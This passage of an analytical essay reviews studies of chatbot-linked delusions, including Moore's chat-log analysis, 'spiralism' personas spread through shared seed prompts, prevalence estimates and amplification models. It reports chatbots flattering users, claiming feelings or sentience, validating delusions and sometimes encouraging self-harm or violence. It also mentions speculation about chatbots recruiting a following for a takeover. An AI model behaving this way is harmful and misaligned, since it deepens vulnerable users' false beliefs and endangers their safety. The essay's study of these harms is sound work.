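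The summaries seldom record what ended a delusion. A specific promise at least gives the user something to check. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) describes how Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles who used ChatGPT, went to the beach one evening in April 2025 for a sunset date with another writer, named Aven, who never came. But finding out that a promise was false may not break the attachment. One user in Moore's study told the chatbot "you're just an AI" and conceded that it might have lied without knowing it, but stayed because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

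### Nineteen chat logs

Moore and colleagues analysed the chats of 19 people, who exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. One person accounts for nearly a third of the messages.

Some of the 19 answered a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, for people who might have been harmed by chatbots. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. The researchers left out logs that were in other languages, could not be processed, or showed no sign of delusion. Their results therefore describe conversations with deluded users but cannot show how common such conversations are.

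They defined 28 kinds of message and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label every message in the logs.

| What the chatbot's message did | Share of chatbot messages |
|---|---|
| Affirmed, flattered or otherwise sided with the user (all kinds together) | more than 70% |
| Gave grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% |
| Claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21.2% |
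| Claimed that other people admired the user | 3.6% |

Measured by the same method, 15.5 per cent of the users' own messages showed delusional thinking. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot at some point claimed to have emotions or presented itself as sentient.

The 70 per cent figure is less worrying than it sounds, because it includes restating what someone has said, which good listeners also do. The 37.5 per cent figure is more troubling. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. But Gemini applied its labels too freely. When human raters checked 560 messages, the majority agreed with only 61 per cent of its labels. The check gave rare and common labels equal weight, so it can't be used to correct any single figure in the table, but some of the true rates may well be lower.

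The study also has no comparison group. If the same chatbots flattered contented users just as much, the flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 became deluded. Margaret Singer's interviews with former members of the Unification Church lacked a comparison group too.

After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, but people in love would talk for longer anyway.

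The researchers checked every message about suicide or violence by hand. They found 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent. Users wrote about harming others 82 times, and the chatbots encouraged them in a third of these cases and discouraged them in a sixth. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and has since replaced.

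### Spiralism

Some users went on to spread what their chatbots had written. Adele Lopez looked through Reddit posts by hand and gave the fullest account in an internet forum post, *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025).

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Users, nearly always of GPT-4o, reported having "awakened" a persona, a character that claimed to be self-aware. By May they were posting the personas' manifestos on Reddit. In June user and persona, now calling themselves a "dyad", began projects together. Some wrote "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", files from which a user could recreate a persona elsewhere. They also founded discussion groups, campaigned for AI rights, and published texts in the hope that companies would train future models on them. Much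 of this writing was about the Spiral, a symbol of self-awareness, endless growth and unity among AIs, and the doctrine is called spiralism.

Lopez thinks the chatbots largely drove these projects, because most of the users had not seemed likely to start one. Users were also upset to find that strangers had published "their" insights, which suggests that GPT-4o had given many people the same ideas separately. But in the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started by pasting in a seed prompt that somebody else had written. Lopez tried a few of these prompts, and they worked about half the time. If a user asks for an awakened being, the chatbot is following her request when it produces one, and people who share prompts on the same forums will end up with similar doctrines.

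Nobody knows how many people followed spiralism. Lopez went through "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts that might fit the pattern, but did not count those that did. The number of posts is a poor guide because a chatbot can write as many as its user will paste, and some users had several personas. Lopez judged that most of the personas harmed their users by feeding false beliefs, but that most cases did not involve psychosis and some were benign.

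Users most often left because they had caught the chatbot in too blatant a lie. The phenomenon subsided in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and OpenAI restored the model within days after they campaigned for its return. A religious movement can usually survive the loss of a building or even a founder, but Spiralism seems to have depended on one version of one product. This is based on Lopez's impression of the posts, not on a count.

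### How many people are affected

The best-known estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* compares this with the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed, which would mean 560,000 people a week. More than a billion people now use AI, and the same rate among a billion users would be 700,000 people. Even if chatbots seriously deluded only one user in a million, that would be 1,000 people.

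But OpenAI did not estimate how many people developed delusions because of chatbots. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so any product this popular will have many users with psychotic symptoms, even if it causes none of them. OpenAI also warns that its system flags some people wrongly. Suppose that 300 of every million users are psychotic or manic in a given week, and that the system detects 240 of them but also mistakenly flags one in 2,000 healthy users, or about 500 people. It would then flag 740 people per million, which is close to OpenAI's figure, but about two-thirds of them would be healthy.

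Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring influence. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They found that about one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion or made things up. About one in 2,100 (0.048 per cent) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 48,000 with such signs.

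Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, most users actively sought confirmation, built on the answer and asked again. Some of those who adopted a distorted belief ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or sent confrontational messages, and most still believed it when the conversation stopped. In separate feedback data, users gave conversations with this potential for distortion a thumbs-up more often than average. Training models only to win immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse.

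Much of what Sharma and colleagues counted is not what a psychiatrist would call delusion. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking, such as whether a partner was a narcissist. Their rate is also per conversation, while OpenAI's is per person, and one person can have many conversations. One of Moore's 19 users had 984. Because Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately, they could not follow a belief that grew over several weeks, and they expect they missed some cases.

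The number of documented cases is far smaller. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, report that the Human Line Project had recorded almost 300, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. The case count is a minimum, because most people who become deluded never write to a support group, and those who still believe their delusions have no reason to. People who do write already think a chatbot caused the harm, just as former members who contacted critics of cults usually had a complaint. The Human Line Project also supplied several of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied and all the reports in the largest survey of cases, so these studies do not independently confirm one another.

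### Cause, amplifier or subject matter

A chatbot might cause delusions in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an existing weakness, or only supply the subject matter for an illness that was coming anyway, as earlier technologies have done. A 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one version through invisible wires attached to the bed, but no one thinks machines caused their illness. A man entering a manic episode might likewise talk to a chatbot all night, and his family would later read the log and see it agreeing with everything he wrote, even if the episode would have happened without it.

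Users' medical histories should help decide between these explanations. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) had clinicians code 185 reports of harm submitted to the Human Line Project, 95 from users and 90 from people close to them. The clinicians found delusions in 102 reports, and in half of those the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs. Only 32 per cent of all the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 6 per cent mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, which seems to suggest that most users had been well beforehand.

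That is probably too optimistic. The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, and 9 per cent of their reports mentioned one, compared with 55 per cent of reports from users. The raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 45 per cent of cases, but often disagreed about which ones. More than half the reports described isolation, and companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot. It is hard to know whether lonely people turned to chatbots or chatbots took the place of friends.

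Age is slightly better evidence against the view that chatbots merely supply the subject matter of the delusions. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that people with these delusions tend to be older than is usual for a first psychosis, and the median age in Morrin's reports was 35. If these people would have become ill anyway, we would expect more of them to be in their late teens and early twenties. But people who contact a support group may be older than those who become ill in general.

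Chandra and colleagues argue that flattery alone could draw a user into delusion. They built a mathematical model in which a chatbot tends to agree with its user, and found that even an ideal reasoner can spiral into a false belief. As a simplified example, suppose a woman gives her new theory of physics a 1 per cent chance of being right. She assumes that the chatbot is 1.5 times as likely to agree with her if the theory is true as if it is false. Each time it agrees, she multiplies her odds by 1.5, and after 20 such replies she is 97 per cent sure. Her arithmetic is correct, but the replies were not evidence for the theory, because the chatbot would have agreed whether or not it was true.

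In the full model, restricting the chatbot to facts reduces the problem but does not remove it, presumably because the chatbot can still choose facts that suit the user. The model shows that a healthy person could be deluded in this way, but it does not show that any of the 19 were.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of influence in chat logs from 19 users, collected in much the same way. They asked whether a chatbot's messages help predict the user's next delusional message, after allowing for what the user had already written. In their model, each delusional message has an effect of strength β on later messages, which shrinks to βe^(−λ*n*) after *n* turns, so a large λ means that the effect fades quickly.

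| Direction of influence | Strength (β) | Turns until half has faded |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User to his or her own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the logs clearly worse. Users affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to keep a delusion going, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse one. Flattery is only part of the problem, because a chatbot that has called someone a genius tends to stick to that claim.

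These results favour amplification, but they don't prove that the chatbot's replies cause delusional messages. A user who is falling ill may send increasingly strange messages in ways that a yes-or-no label misses, and the chatbot's replies may reflect that strangeness. The replies would then help to predict her next delusional message without causing it, much as a falling barometer predicts rain. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes and labelling errors could affect their results. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Dupré (2026) quotes Jared Moore as saying, with similar caution, that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

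The timing of the cases also suggests that changes to ChatGPT may have contributed. Where Morrin's reports gave a date, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and ChatGPT began to remember earlier chats. But the number of users was also growing, and newspapers were starting to write about such cases, which gave people a name for what had happened to them.

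The explanation may differ between users. It is hard to attribute the case of the user who wanted to alert the space agencies to existing illness alone, because the false physics came from the chatbot. For the many users with an earlier diagnosis, it seems more likely that the chatbot amplified an existing illness. Companies could learn more without trying to delude anybody. They could release a version they expect to be safer to randomly chosen users first, then compare how many people in each group show signs of psychosis over the following months.

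### Comparisons with cults

Clinical researchers mostly use other comparisons. Mehta and colleagues liken the cases to *folie à deux*, in which two people in close contact reinforce a shared delusion. Morrin and colleagues, several of them psychiatrists, write about flattery, heavy use and isolation. The comparison with religion comes mainly from people interested in spiralism. Lopez calls spiralism quasi-religious and considers whether chatbots were gathering a "cult-following" for a later takeover, but thinks the pattern more likely arose without a plan. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* calls the phenomenon as much sociological and theological as clinical.

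Lopez prefers the comparison with a parasite, but one commenter objected that Christianity could be described the same way, as a strange kind of text that makes its hosts put up large buildings and recruit new hosts. That description would leave out the main thing, that Christians believe Christianity is true. Likewise, users who think a conscious being is trapped and asking for help are doing what kind people would do if that were true. Lopez replied that the users' willingness is beside the point, since an ant infected by a mind-altering fungus might feel happy too.

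This reply has the same weakness as the case for deprogramming, because it treats sincere agreement as a symptom. But the commenter showed only that the users' reasons make sense. Molko's reasons for staying at Boonville also made sense, even though some were based on lies.

Users in the chatbot cases describe constant affection, a special mission and a ready answer to every doubt, much as accounts of cults do. But a recruit at Boonville was surrounded by people who agreed with each other, whereas most of these users were alone with a chatbot and the people around them disagreed. Like the single ally in Asch's experiments, a chatbot can help a user hold out against family and friends, even when the family and friends are right, and it is available at any hour.

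It is also unclear who did the recruiting. The Unification Church wanted members and donations, and its recruiters worked to get them. An AI company gains from long conversations and paid subscriptions, but it does not benefit when a customer believes that it tortures its own product. One of Moore's users told the chatbot, "I'm going to stop paying the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here".
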